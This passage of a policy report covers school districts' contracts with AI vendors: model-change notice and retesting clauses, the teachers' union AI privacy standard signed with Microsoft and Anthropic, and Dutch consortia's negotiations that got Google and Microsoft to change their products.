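A contract can require the vendor to freeze the version, which means keeping the tested model for a fixed period. Test results then stay valid, and teachers know what to expect. But a frozen model keeps its faults and stays vulnerable to any new tricks pupils discover for getting around its restrictions. The vendor also can't freeze a model for longer than the developer offers it. After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available to companies that build their own products, so a vendor may be able to promise one school term, but probably not five years.

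Freezing the legal terms is easier. In terms for federal buyers, OpenAI agrees that later material changes to its policies won't apply unless the customer accepts them, although using a new service counts as acceptance.

**Advance notice of updates, with a right to refuse them,** is a small burden on the vendor and lets a district prepare. But the right to refuse is useful only if the old version stays available or the district can leave with a refund. Most districts also couldn't tell from a notice whether to refuse. For example, a vendor might announce "improved reasoning and a warmer tone", and the district might not realize that the warmer tone could make the product less safe.

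**Retesting** is the only option that shows whether the new version is safe. By the earlier estimates, a test of 100 new conversations costs about $2,500, or $5 per district if 500 districts share the cost. But retesting takes time, and a product that changes every week would need constant testing.

The best clause combines them, with retesting as the main protection:

> The vendor must notify the buyer 30 days before it changes the AI model, the safety instructions it gives the model, or the features that pupils can talk to. Pupils may not use the new version until it passes the buyer's safety test. Until then, the vendor must either keep the old version running or switch the feature off and refund its fees. The vendor may make urgent security fixes immediately, but the new version must pass the test within 14 days. The vendor must record which model version produced each answer and send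 the buyer a summary every month.

The clause needs its last sentence because the buyer can't otherwise detect a breach. A vendor could still falsify its records, but that would be deliberate fraud rather than forgetting to send an email. The clause lets the vendor correct a typo or redesign a menu without asking permission.

### The vendors' case against heavy terms

Vendors have reasonable objections to contracts like this. Druckerman and Green, one a lawyer at the firm Venable and the other privacy counsel at the education company Cengage Learning, describe common points of conflict, including very short deadlines for reporting breaches, demands to fix every flaw however minor, and requests for new security measures without extra payment. Customers also often ask vendors to accept unlimited liability, while insurers are charging more to cover data breaches and covering less.

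Demanding contract terms can also delay purchases. If a company's lawyers need three months to negotiate a $6,000 sale, pupils wait for the product and the company may lose money on it. Like long RFPs, such terms favor large companies, which are the suppliers a district has the least power over.

Contract terms that require a vendor to name its model, record the version and give notice of changes cost little, because a competent company needs to know these things anyway. Independent testing costs more, but one test can serve every customer, so a vendor with many districts could recover the cost through a small price increase.

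A standard AI appendix would also reduce delay, much as the NDPA spared vendors what Access 4 Learning Community calls "one-off" contracts with over 13,000 districts. It would save less time on tests, since a common form doesn't make them faster to run.

Vendors are largely right to object to unlimited liability. A startup can't sensibly risk its existence over a $6,000 contract, and a large claim against a bankrupt company such as AllHere is worth little. A fixed cap backed by proof of insurance would protect schools better. But a very low cap shifts the cost of harm from the company that could have prevented it to the district and its families.

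Buyers can avoid shutting out small firms by matching the terms to the risk. A lesson planner that holds no pupil data needs few of these clauses. A consortium could also pay for a small company's first safety test. Exempting small companies from the test would be a mistake, because schools shouldn't give children a tutor whose maker can't afford to find out how it answers a suicidal child. Requiring the test will keep some good products out of schools, which is a loss.

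Druckerman and Green advise companies to prepare fallback positions before they negotiate, and districts can do the same. A small district could give up unlimited liability, its own right to send in auditors, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting breaches. It should keep the training ban, notice of model changes, test evidence, and the right to leave with a refund.

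## Adopting the teachers' union agreement with AI companies

A small district no longer has to bargain with Microsoft for a ban on training AI with its pupils' data, because the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, has already negotiated one. The AFT announced the AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools with Microsoft on September 9, 2026, and with Anthropic on November 10. Districts can include its ten principles in their own contracts with these companies. The standard's data protections are strong, but its requirements for how a product must behave are much weaker.

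### Who the parties are

Formally, each company's agreement is with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center for teachers in New York City, and no school district is a party. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the academy began in July 2025 as a five-year, $23 million partnership of the AFT with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, signed the Microsoft agreement for the academy, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed for the company.

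The academy therefore polices companies that help pay for it. This conflict of interest is more serious because the academy has a lot of discretion over how to respond to a breach. But the union hasn't simply promoted its partners' products. In May 2026 it called for a ban on pupils' use of AI in elementary schools, which would take business away from those companies.

In September, Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" to make a similar agreement (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*). Anthropic signed two months later. On December 2, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools* listed only Microsoft and Anthropic as adopters of the standard. The list omitted OpenAI and Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools. A district that relies on Google can copy the standard's text into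 its own demands, but Google has no duty to accept it.

### How a district adds the terms

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) gives each company 90 days from signing to offer the protections to any American district that asks. The protections can go into the district's data privacy agreement, its license or a separate addendum. The wording may differ if the protection is at least as strong. Microsoft promised in a fact sheet, also titled *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, that from November 1 districts could add the terms to existing agreements without renegotiating or renewing them.

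Gioino reported that Smith went further and said the protections would take effect for every district on November 1, even districts that did nothing. The signed text doesn't support this, because it applies the principles to a customer "who has opted in", and Microsoft's fact sheet describes terms that districts "can add". A district should send Microsoft a written request and keep the signed addendum, because a remark at a press conference would be hard to enforce.

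Once the terms are in its contract, a district can enforce them without the union's help. It can end the contract if Microsoft fails to fix a serious breach, and it can seek damages. The district has only the remedies that its agreement with Microsoft or the law already provides, so any liability cap in that agreement still applies.

The standard can't reduce protections a district already has. For example, a district that has signed the National Data Privacy Agreement keeps its right to end the contract over any breach. The addendum should state which document prevails if the two conflict.

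The standard also includes a 25-step checklist for the academy's privacy officer to complete before using a product. The steps include testing whether data can be exported, reviewing how the product responds to a crisis, and confirming that companion features are unavailable. A district could borrow this checklist.

### What the companies must do

The training ban is the strongest part of the standard. Companies may not use pupils' or teachers' prompts or files, or the AI's replies, to train or improve any AI model. The ban never expires, and it covers data collected before the agreement, artificial data made from real conversations, and de-identified data. Covering de-identified data closes a gap in the National Data Privacy Agreement.

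The one exception is for safety and security. A company may process conversations to detect or prevent harm such as suicide, grooming and hacking, and may use them to improve the safeguards that do this. Microsoft could use a pupil's message about suicide to improve its self-harm detector, but not to improve Copilot's writing. The exception is sensible because a detector built only from invented messages may not recognise how real pupils talk.

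Compliance will be hard to police because a company may build a safety function into a larger model that also does other work. The company must show that each use meets the conditions. If the academy asks, a senior officer must also sign a yearly statement that nothing learned from the data has moved from safety systems into other products.

A looser rule covers "telemetry", which means de-identified technical records of how people use a product. Companies may use telemetry to improve products, but not to train generative models. Sparks notes that de-identification is unreliable. In several studies, AI models identified people by combining background facts with writing style, although none of the studies used pupils' data.

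**Companions.** The standard bans features designed to create emotional attachment, simulate friendship or keep pupils engaged longer than the learning task requires. The word "designed" makes the ban hard to enforce, because a district may have to show what the company intended. England's rule against human names and avatars is cruder but easier to check.

Districts must be able to switch off "agentic" AI features for pupils. These features act for the user, for example by sending a message or submitting work. Those that take consequential actions outside the company's own systems must be off by default. A Microsoft agent that fills in a form on a college's website would start switched off, but one that hands in homework through Teams might not, because Teams is Microsoft's own system.

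Under the union agreement, a company must notify the district within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed or reasonably suspected data breach. Under the National Data Privacy Agreement, suspicion alone does not trigger the deadline. Both agreements require notice only of data breaches, so a company does not have to report dangerous advice from a chatbot.

Under the teachers' union agreement, companies have up to 180 days to delete data after a district starts the process. The National Data Privacy Agreement allows 60 days, and a district with both agreements should keep that shorter deadline.

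**Changes to the product.** A company may not activate "material changes to how the AI operates" without notice and a way for the district to manage the settings. This might cover a new underlying model, which the National Data Privacy Agreement doesn't seem to cover. But the principle sets no notice period and lets the company post the notice on a website. The checklist mentions "required 30-day notices", but the principles don't require them. A district should write a 30-day notice period into its addendum and state that replacing the model counts as a material change.

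### The certificates

Companies must hold or be pursuing several independent certificates. SOC 2 Type II is an audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers security management, ISO 27701 covers privacy management, and ISO 42001 covers AI management.

Microsoft lists ISO 27001 and 27701 certificates for Microsoft 365, its office suite, that are valid until July 2027. Its SOC 2 entry shows a renewal in September 2025 and a "bridge letter" through August 2026. A bridge letter is a company's own statement covering the time since its last audit. Microsoft signed the standard on September 7, after the period the letter covers, so a district should ask for newer SOC 2 evidence.

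Microsoft doesn't yet have the AI certificate for its education products and aims to get it by December 31, 2027. Since the standard runs for two years, Microsoft could comply without the certificate for almost 16 of the 24 months. The certificate would show that Microsoft has a sound process for managing AI, but not that a particular product responds well to a suicidal child.

### Tests without a pass mark

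The standard requires companies to test for safety and fairness. They must evaluate their protections against content about self-harm, suicide, abuse and violence, including their crisis procedures. They must also test regularly for fairness, test their tools with diverse groups of pupils, and publish each product's known limitations and failure modes. If a company doesn't provide a required evaluation, the academy can treat this as a serious breach and pause its own use of the product.

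But the standard doesn't set a pass mark, a method or a minimum number of tests. A company whose product mishandled ten of 50 messages about suicide would still have evaluated its protections. The standard also doesn't require an outsider to test the AI's answers, or the company to publish the results of its safety tests. Its closest requirement to this is for documents with "aggregated performance data", but it doesn't specify which kinds of performance they must cover.

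The fairness rule is also weak. A company may release a tool that works materially worse for pupils with disabilities or pupils learning English if it discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it, and the rule sets no deadline for the plan.

The rules on security are much more exact. An outside tester must try to break into the product every year, and the company must fix critical and high-severity flaws within 30 days and medium ones within 90. Security testing is an established industry with familiar grades of severity, so these terms were probably easier to agree on. Someone still has to create a comparable convention for testing how an AI tutor treats a distressed child. A district can start by attaching a requirement like the 300-message self-harm test to its addendum, though the standard doesn't oblige Microsoft to accept it.

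#### The equity study

Within 12 months, each company must also fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication. The company may offer technical advice but may not edit, delay or suppress the findings.

The study may still reveal little about a particular product, because the standard sets no minimum budget and doesn't require the researchers to study the sponsor's own products. The company also doesn't have to share pupils' real conversations, so the researchers may have to rely on public data, separate studies or invented examples. This protects privacy, but the results may not match what happens in classrooms.

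Districts can't enforce a company's promise to pay for the study. If the company doesn't pay, only the academy and the union can complain, and they can use only the standard's own process of notice, discussion and repair.

### Which Microsoft products are covered

The standard covers generative AI that is "primarily designed and marketed" for pupils, teachers and school administrators and that they use through a school's agreement. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, communication, search, cloud computing and software development, even when schools buy them. The standard doesn't list the products it covers, so the table shows how it probably applies to products that Sparks or the standard mentions and to two general cases.

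| Product | Likely covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Zone, a classroom program | Yes, if the feature uses generative AI | Microsoft markets it to teachers |
| Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress | Yes, with an exception | The standard exempts them by name from its list of banned data practices |
| Copilot Notebooks | Unclear | Microsoft pitches it to pupils, but Copilot is also an office product |
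| Copilot in Word or Outlook | Probably not | These are general office products |
| Another company's tutor running on Microsoft's cloud | Probably not | The standard excludes cloud products |

This exclusion could be the standard's biggest weakness, because districts often give teachers AI through office suites. If Copilot in Word isn't covered, the standard wouldn't protect a pupil who used it to write an essay, although the district's other agreements with Microsoft would still apply.

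A district can settle the question before it signs by asking Microsoft to list every covered product by name. It could propose a sentence like this:

> These terms apply to every generative AI feature that pupils or teachers can use through a school account, including features of general-purpose products. Microsoft must list these features in an attachment and update the list before it adds a new feature.

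Microsoft may refuse because the sentence requires more than the standard offers. If it does, the district would at least know which features to switch off for pupils.

### What happens if a company breaks the rules

The academy must first talk with the company about a remedy. The company then has a "reasonable" period to repair the breach, depending on the breach's complexity and risk. The standard sets no maximum. While the company is working diligently on a repair, the academy can't remove the company merely because the work is unfinished. If they disagree about whether a breach happened or how long the repair should take, senior representatives must discuss it before any removal.

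Some flexibility in repair time is reasonable, because a complicated security flaw may take longer to fix than a missing document. But a company could spend months on a repair while pupils keep using the product. The academy, the union and affected districts can ask a court to stop serious ongoing harm immediately, though a small district would struggle to pay for the case.

The academy's main penalty is to remove the company from the standard and announce the removal. The company must then stop advertising its participation and publish the removal on its own website. It usually gets at least five business days to comment before the announcement. The academy can also sue, but it would usually lose little money from a breach in a school it doesn't run, so the company probably has little reason to fear damages. Removal could embarrass Microsoft, and districts might notice, but it carries no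 fine.

A company can also leave voluntarily on 60 days' written notice. The standard clearly requires a company that the academy removes to keep honoring terms already in districts' contracts. It is less clear about a company that leaves by choice, so a district's addendum should state that the terms last as long as the contract.

The standard also has conflicting rules for reporting data breaches after a contract ends. Principle 9 requires the company to report breaches for as long as it or a subprocessor holds the data. Principle 10 ends that duty after two years or when the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first. If a court case forces Microsoft to keep a district's records for three years, and hackers steal them in the third year, only Principle 9 would require Microsoft to report the breach. The district should copy Principle 9's rule into its addendum.

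### Anthropic's agreement

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has nearly the same opening terms as Microsoft's, including the definitions, the two-year term, the training ban and the exclusion of general-purpose products.

The standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, its AI tool for educators, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which relied on information from the union. The AFT (2026) described the standard as enforceable in "thousands" of schools.

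Automatic coverage is better for small districts, which might never send a request. But the agreement with Anthropic, like Microsoft's, has a clause making the terms available "upon request", and it also refers to customers who have opted in. The automatic coverage may come from Anthropic's own school terms. A district should ask Anthropic which clause applies the standard to its contract.

Anthropic says Claude for Teachers is only for educators aged 18 or over, so the rules on companions and pupils' agents matter less for this product than the rules on data. Teachers might still upload pupils' work. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August that doing so without further district approval could violate FERPA, the federal student records law.

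Teachers can also open individual accounts. Anthropic's individual teacher accounts have their own terms and a data processing agreement, and Anthropic doesn't train its models on the chats or files. But the standard defines a customer as an educational institution, so it doesn't appear to cover a district just because a teacher there signs up alone. The district may have no contract to enforce.

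Education Week (2026) reported at the launch in July that Claude for Teachers also includes Claude Code and Cowork, agentic tools that teachers could use to analyze class data. Claude Code is a software development tool, and the standard excludes general-purpose development products. Anthropic and the academy could reasonably argue that the standard covers Claude Code when it comes as part of a teachers' product, but a district that allows it should get written confirmation of this.

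Anthropic's rules are stricter than the standard on at least one point. The company promises to delete its copies of a departing district's data within 30 days, rather than the standard's 180, except where the law requires it to keep them.

### How strong the agreement is said to be

Weingarten called the Microsoft agreement "iron-clad" and said it had "real teeth" in the AFT's announcement. Some public descriptions went beyond the signed text.

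| Public description | Signed text |
|---|---|
| Pupils "can never be tracked" (AFT) | A district can approve tracking in writing, and there is an exception for documented safety or operational needs |
| AI can't make decisions without human oversight (AFT) | The system must allow for human review or prior approval |
| Every district is covered from November 1 (Smith, in Gioino) | The principles apply to districts that opt in |
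| A permanent duty to report data breaches (Sparks) | The duty ends at the latest when nobody holds the data |

Weingarten has also called the agreement a "very important first step", which is a fairer description. Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that she eventually wants its safeguards "embedded in law". Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate, said the agreement starts to "level the playing field" for schools. But he supports the city's limits on pupils' use of AI, and told Sparks that trained teachers should examine the products before the city considers lifting the limits.

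Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, praised the limits on data collection and training. But its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) objected that schools have to carry out and enforce the contract, which Fairplay considers a job for regulators. The details support this objection. For example, districts have to turn off memory features that their deletion rules don't cover, and often have to get parents' consent for children under 13.

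Fairplay, which wants a five-year pause, had a larger complaint that the agreement avoids whether pupils should use these products at all. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger" because it did too little about pupils' well-being and learning. Her criticism is too harsh on the data terms, which give districts rights that many lacked. It is more accurate about learning, since a company could meet all ten principles with a tutoring product from which pupils learn nothing.

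Amelia Vance, a lawyer who specializes in student privacy, told Keierleber that the new standard was far from the first industry-led effort. Unlike the retired Student Privacy Pledge, it lets a district put the promises into its contract, but this helps only the districts that do so.

### How many districts have used it

About two dozen districts had "expressed interest" in adding the terms by December 2, according to Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools. That is about 0.2% of the country's more than 13,000 districts. These districts may not have signed an addendum, and Keierleber's report doesn't give the number of completed addenda.

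One month is too short to judge the standard, because even a simple addendum may have to wait for a district's lawyer or school board. Some districts may also have heard that the protections would apply automatically. The union's figure for Anthropic is much larger, but it counts schools that the standard is supposed to cover automatically, so it doesn't show how many districts have read the terms or checked their contracts.

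On December 2, four days before the deadline, Microsoft published one of the things the standard required, a guide for schools and families called *Understanding AI for Schools*. It explains how Microsoft's education products work, what protections they have and how much control administrators have over them, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Highlights AI Safety in New Guide for Schools* (2026). Under the standard, however, such guides are for information only, and a district can't hold Microsoft to them. A district that wants to rely on a protection in the guide should copy it into its contract.

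## Bargaining for changes to the product

The teachers' union standard gives American districts better promises about products that Microsoft and Anthropic have already built. Dutch schools and universities went further and got Google and Microsoft to change their products. Google developed a separate version of ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebook laptops, for Dutch education.

Three organizations did the bargaining. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, vocational colleges and research institutions, and SIVON is the equivalent for primary and secondary schools. SLM Rijk (SLM), an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for the central government. All three relied on technical investigations by Privacy Company, a consultancy.

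### Ten high risks in Google's school software

The case began with a data protection impact assessment of Google Workspace for Education, a package that includes documents, video calls and classroom software. Privacy Company carried it out for the University of Groningen and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. According to Nas and Terra (2021), in *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education*, the first version, from July 2020, identified ten high risks and three low ones. It advised universities not to use the product until Google had dealt with the high risks.

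Several of the risks came from Google's control over the data. European law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which may use it only on the controller's instructions. Schools need their software supplier to be a processor. But Google acted as a controller for "diagnostic data", the records of how each person uses the software. It listed 17 purposes for this data and could change the list at any time. Schools couldn't solve this by asking parents for consent, because consent has to be freely given and a pupil can't easily refuse the software the class uses.

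The three Dutch organizations negotiated with Google until February 2021. Google agreed to use customers' data for only three purposes, to keep it out of advertising and market research, and to accept audits. These concessions were useful, but the first round fully resolved only two of the ten high risks, which concerned default settings and the use of one Google account for different services.

### A deadline before the new school year

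In March 2021, SURF and SIVON asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. On May 31, the authority warned schools and universities that schools should stop using Workspace before the school year began on August 21 if the high risks remained, and it gave the two education ministers the same advice.

This threat was serious for Google because 52% of Dutch primary schools and 36% of secondary schools used Workspace. It was also serious for the schools. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) pointed out that administrators, already overstressed after a year of online teaching, would have had to switch software during their summer holiday.

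Thirty-eight days after the warning, on July 8, the ministers told parliament that Google had agreed to deal with the other eight risks. Some of the work required large changes to Google's systems, so the agreement gave Google until June 2023 to finish it. Schools could therefore start the year with temporary safeguards and a signed commitment.

### What Google agreed to change

| Problem | Google's commitment | What schools still had to do |
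|---|---|---|
| 17 changeable purposes for diagnostic data | Three fixed purposes, with Google as processor | Sign the new privacy amendment |
| 33 broad commercial purposes for data from ChromeOS and the Chrome browser, including advertising | New versions in which Google is only a processor | Change settings, or use another browser, until the new versions arrived |
| The same 33 purposes for YouTube, Maps and other extra services | No change to Google's role as controller | Block these services on school accounts |
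| Little information about what Google collected | More documentation and a tool for inspecting the data | Compare the documentation with what the tool showed |

The three permitted purposes are to provide and improve the services, to fix security threats and bugs, and to deliver updates. These are still fairly broad, since "updates" can include new features. Google also kept some purposes of its own. The central government's version of the deal lists seven, including billing, capacity planning and abuse detection (Nas and Terra, 2024, *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*). But Google can no longer add new purposes at will.

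The ChromeOS commitment mattered most to primary schools, many of which used Chromebooks. Google delivered the new version, according to Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education*. An American district that signs a privacy agreement for ChromeOS gets rules about how Google may use the data, whereas the Dutch bargaining also produced different software.

### Checking that Google had done it

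The Dutch buyers paid for a second investigation to check whether Google had kept its promises. In June 2023, Privacy Company concluded that Google had made all the agreed improvements. Two risks remained, both involving access by Google employees in seven countries outside the European Union. A further study resolved both risks for ordinary use, but schools still need extra encryption for video calls about sensitive subjects such as a pupil's illness.

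The government's 2024 report compares each commitment with what Google did. Most of the comparisons are favorable, though a few of the measures are less useful than they sound. For example, the new inspection tool shows only the last 24 hours of data, so administrators have to request older records. Nas and Terra also found that one of Google's notices still allowed the company to use data to recommend other products, which the contract prohibits. They rated this a low risk because the contract overrides the notice.

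While checking the old promises, the investigators found five new problems. The Dutch organizations already had regular talks with Google, so they could raise the problems there without starting another public dispute.

Privacy Company was judging fixes for faults it had found itself, and its clients presumably hoped to keep using Workspace, but some outside evidence supports its conclusion. In 2022, researchers in the United Kingdom found that several outside companies, including data brokers, seemed to have access to children's online activity when pupils moved from school systems to other services. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2024, the data was better protected. A school's data protection officer told them that Google's platforms now required an administrator's permission before sharing such data.

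Hooper, Atabey and Pothong (2024), in *Enforcement action improves privacy for children in education*, attribute the improvement to regulatory action that began with the Dutch work. They may well be right, but regulators in several countries had acted by then, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the Dutch work.

### Microsoft's AI assistant

The Dutch buyers later used the same approach on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. It can draw on an institution's internal documents and email. SURF had the paid education version investigated. In December 2024 it published a report that identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to Computable. Only adults could get a license, so the case mainly concerned university staff and students.

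The high risks were:

- Microsoft didn't make clear what personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot.
- People who asked for their data received incomplete and incomprehensible answers.
- Microsoft kept some coded data for an unknown period, which might allow somebody to identify the people in it.
- Copilot could generate false or incomplete information about people, and users might not notice.

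SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. SLM, the central government's office, reached the same conclusion in its *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025), which said this could change if talks with Microsoft in January went well. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025), staff and students could use Copilot only if their institution allowed it. A university could therefore follow the advice by leaving a new feature switched off, which is much easier than replacing the software that runs its classes.

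Microsoft negotiated and set out its commitments to SLM in a letter. In September 2025, SURF lowered its assessment to two medium risks and nine low ones. It no longer advised against using Copilot but recommended restraint.

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) shows how much this depended on the institutions. They had to write AI policies, block Copilot's access to Bing, decide which tasks were suitable and monitor the quality of the work. SURF also asked them to send it a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data. This is a good use of a cooperative because one university might dismiss a false statement about a student as a fluke, but SURF could see if ten universities had the same problem.

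SURF planned to reassess the product after six months. The results came out in May 2026, and *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), published by Microsoft, presented them as confirmation that institutions could use Copilot responsibly. However, *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that SURF still saw some privacy risks, and links to a SURF notice that describes them as still "orange" despite improvements. According to both accounts, the medium risks remained. The bargaining had made rapid progress in 2025 but had since stalled on the hardest problems.

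### Why the companies agreed

The two rounds with Google make a useful comparison because the buyers, the seller and the product were the same.

| | Google, first round | Google, second round | Copilot, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical investigation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published findings | Only near the end | Yes | Yes |
| Joint negotiation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator's public warning | No | Yes | Apparently not |
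| Deadline for leaving | No | August 21, 2021 | No |
| Result | Two of ten high risks resolved in about seven months | Agreement on the other eight within 38 days of the warning | Four high risks reduced to two medium and two low in nine months |

The regulator's warning probably made the largest difference in the second round. Until then, Google could reasonably assume that schools would complain and keep using Workspace. After the warning, a school that stayed risked breaking the law, so the threat to leave became credible even though leaving would have been very hard on the school. The deadline also meant that Google couldn't wait for the buyers to give up.

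The warning mattered, but so did the preparation by SURF and SIVON. They had asked for the authority's advice, and they could give it a detailed list of faults because they had paid for an investigation. If a regulator had simply told Google to "respect children's privacy", the engineers would not have known what to fix. SURF and SIVON had also spent months discussing repairs with Google, which helps explain how the parties could finish so quickly.

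Joint negotiation was worthwhile for both sides because Google could settle with the whole Dutch education sector at once, and no single school had to pay for the investigation or persuade Google to negotiate.

The effect of publishing the findings is harder to isolate because they came out in the same months as the regulator's advice. The Copilot case suggests that publication and a negative recommendation can be enough to win changes when the product is optional. SURF could tell universities to wait, and Microsoft had a new product to sell. Workspace was already in daily use in half of the country's primary schools, so the buyers needed more help to make their threat believable.

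The same method worked on a smaller company. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported in July 2026 that AFAS was changing its widely used personnel and payroll software after SURF found 14 high risks in it. SURF probably needs a regulator less when it is a major customer of the company it is negotiating with.

### Denmark's dispute over Chromebooks

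Pressure from a regulator was not enough on its own to solve the problem quickly in Denmark. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority went further than the Dutch warning and banned Workspace and Chromebooks in Helsingør's schools. It objected to unclear data processing and to missing or problematic privacy controls, and it upheld the ban in August. Yet in January 2024 it found that 53 municipalities were breaking data protection law in their use of the same products and ordered them to comply, according to Hooper and colleagues.

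The most likely explanation is that a ban in one town costs Google very little. The Dutch warning covered a whole country and supported negotiators who already had a list of fixes for Google to accept. The comparison is imperfect because Danish municipalities may have used different settings and contracts, but it suggests that a regulator's power works best when buyers have organized before the regulator acts.

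Google had agreed to the Dutch terms a year before the ban in Helsingør, but Danish schools evidently didn't get the full benefit. Google made its main concessions in agreements with the Dutch public sector. Buyers elsewhere could cite those concessions as proof that the changes were possible, but they still had to ask for them.

Regulators also tend to pressure the school rather than the company. In December 2023, Iceland's data protection authority fined five municipalities after finding that Google had processed data beyond their instructions. A consortium that brings a regulator into a dispute will probably see its own members take some of the blame.

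### What the bargaining left unsolved

#### Settings left to each school

The Google deal removed the high risks only for schools that took steps themselves. Privacy Company's 2021 checklist for administrators had more than 30 items, including 11 settings for Chromebooks and the Chrome browser. Some were one-time choices, such as selecting the account type for children. Others, such as teaching staff to embed YouTube videos instead of sending pupils to YouTube, worked only if staff remembered them during lessons.

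Each school also had to do its own data protection impact assessment, because the Dutch authority said a school couldn't just refer to the national one. SIVON provides a model to work from, but it is useful only if the school also checks its own settings.

Privacy Company recommends storing pupils' files in the European Union, but a school needs a paid version of Workspace to do this. A school on the free version therefore can't take all the recommended precautions.

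Google could have handled many of these settings itself. If nearly every school should block a service, Google could switch it off by default, as it already does with some features on accounts for children. A buyer's list of demands should include safe default settings, because a company can change a default once, while thousands of schools each have to find the setting, understand it and keep it in place. Hooper and colleagues found a similar problem in Britain, where schools still struggled with complicated policies and had little real control over how Google used data.

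#### Inaccurate answers

Google could limit its use of diagnostic data by changing contracts and systems, but nobody knows how to make a language model's output about people always accurate. Copilot might summarize a student's emails and wrongly list an exam as missed, and a busy tutor might believe it.

Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so users should check its output. The company puts a warning below each answer. The security service of the Dutch municipalities considered this inadequate in a note on Copilot (IBD, 2025). It said that people trust computers too much, that the chatbot format encourages misplaced trust, and that Microsoft does too little to counter it.

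The municipalities have the better argument. A warning that looks the same below every answer doesn't help a user pick out the false one, and people use an assistant to avoid reading all the original documents. Buyers couldn't reasonably demand perfect accuracy, but they could demand features that make checking easier, such as a link from each statement about a person to the email or file behind it. They could then test whether users catch more errors.

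Copilot has a filter meant to stop it from judging employees on the basis of workplace messages, but filters can also remove information that belongs in an answer. Privacy Company kept the remaining risks at medium partly because institutions couldn't switch off or adjust Copilot's filters and didn't have enough information about how they worked.

#### Eighteen months of records

Microsoft can keep Copilot's diagnostic data for up to 18 months. SURF considers this excessive, while Microsoft says the limit is lawful and is a general policy for its 365 services. Google says it keeps most types of service data for at most 180 days. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference suggests that a large company can run office software with a shorter limit.

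Microsoft's refusal also fits the other cases. The company made concessions that let Dutch institutions start buying Copilot. Once SURF allowed limited use, Microsoft had less to gain from changing a policy that covers all its 365 apps.

User demand further weakens the buyers' bargaining position. The University of Twente announced a Copilot trial for 250 employees in September 2026, despite the remaining risks. Its security chief told Kuipers that many people there already used AI and that it was better to provide a safe version than to hold it back. He also said expanding the university's own AI model to serve everyone would be too expensive. The decision was reasonable for one university, but if most members do the same, SURF loses much of its bargaining power with Microsoft.

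SURF is trying to give its members another option. Its EduGenAI service offers open models in SURF's own data center and lets members use commercial models without revealing users' identities, according to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI*. SURF (2026) has announced that in January 2027 members will get access to a broader AI infrastructure for education and research. A good alternative could strengthen SURF's bargaining position even if most institutions keep Microsoft, because Microsoft would know that they could leave.

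### What an American consortium would lack

An American consortium could copy the Dutch investigation fairly easily. If a thorough study of one AI product costs $300,000 and 500 districts split the bill, each would pay $600, and the study would be far more informative than 500 questionnaires. The consortium would need the right to publish the findings, so it should avoid signing a confidentiality agreement in exchange for access.

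It would find the other parts of the Dutch method harder to copy:

- **A single negotiator.** The Netherlands had one cooperative for schools, one for higher education and one government office, all working together. The United States has no equivalent. The state alliances behind the National Data Privacy Agreement could form a bargaining group, but for now they mostly share contract terms.
- **A regulator that can make staying illegal.** American officials can sue companies, as New Mexico's attorney general sued Google in 2020, but none is likely to tell every district in the country to stop using a product before the next school year.
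- **A legal standard for the vendor to meet.** The Dutch negotiators could argue that Google was breaking specific rules of European law. FERPA, the American law on student records, gives districts much less to point to, especially if their complaint is about what an AI tutor said to a child.

A consortium could gain some bargaining power if its members agreed before the talks to all switch off a feature on a set date unless the vendor had repaired it. The agreement should be binding, because otherwise each district will hope that the others carry out the threat. A state education department could strengthen the threat by making the deadline a rule for all its schools, much as Victoria bars its schools from adopting products with bad ratings.

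A few large American states acting together would also be a far bigger customer than the Netherlands, so Google and Microsoft would find it expensive to ignore them.

The lack of a legal standard is the hardest problem to solve, and the Dutch haven't solved it for AI either. They could challenge Copilot's false statements about people because European law requires personal data to be accurate. That law would be little help against a tutor that does a pupil's homework or flatters her into depending on it. SLM began a broader study of Copilot's possible effects on fundamental rights but paused it because the method didn't suit a general-purpose AI system. An American consortium that wants to bargain over a product's behavior would have to propose its own standard, such as the 300-message self-harm test, and persuade the vendor to accept it before arguing about the results.

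## Monitoring vendors and enforcing the contract

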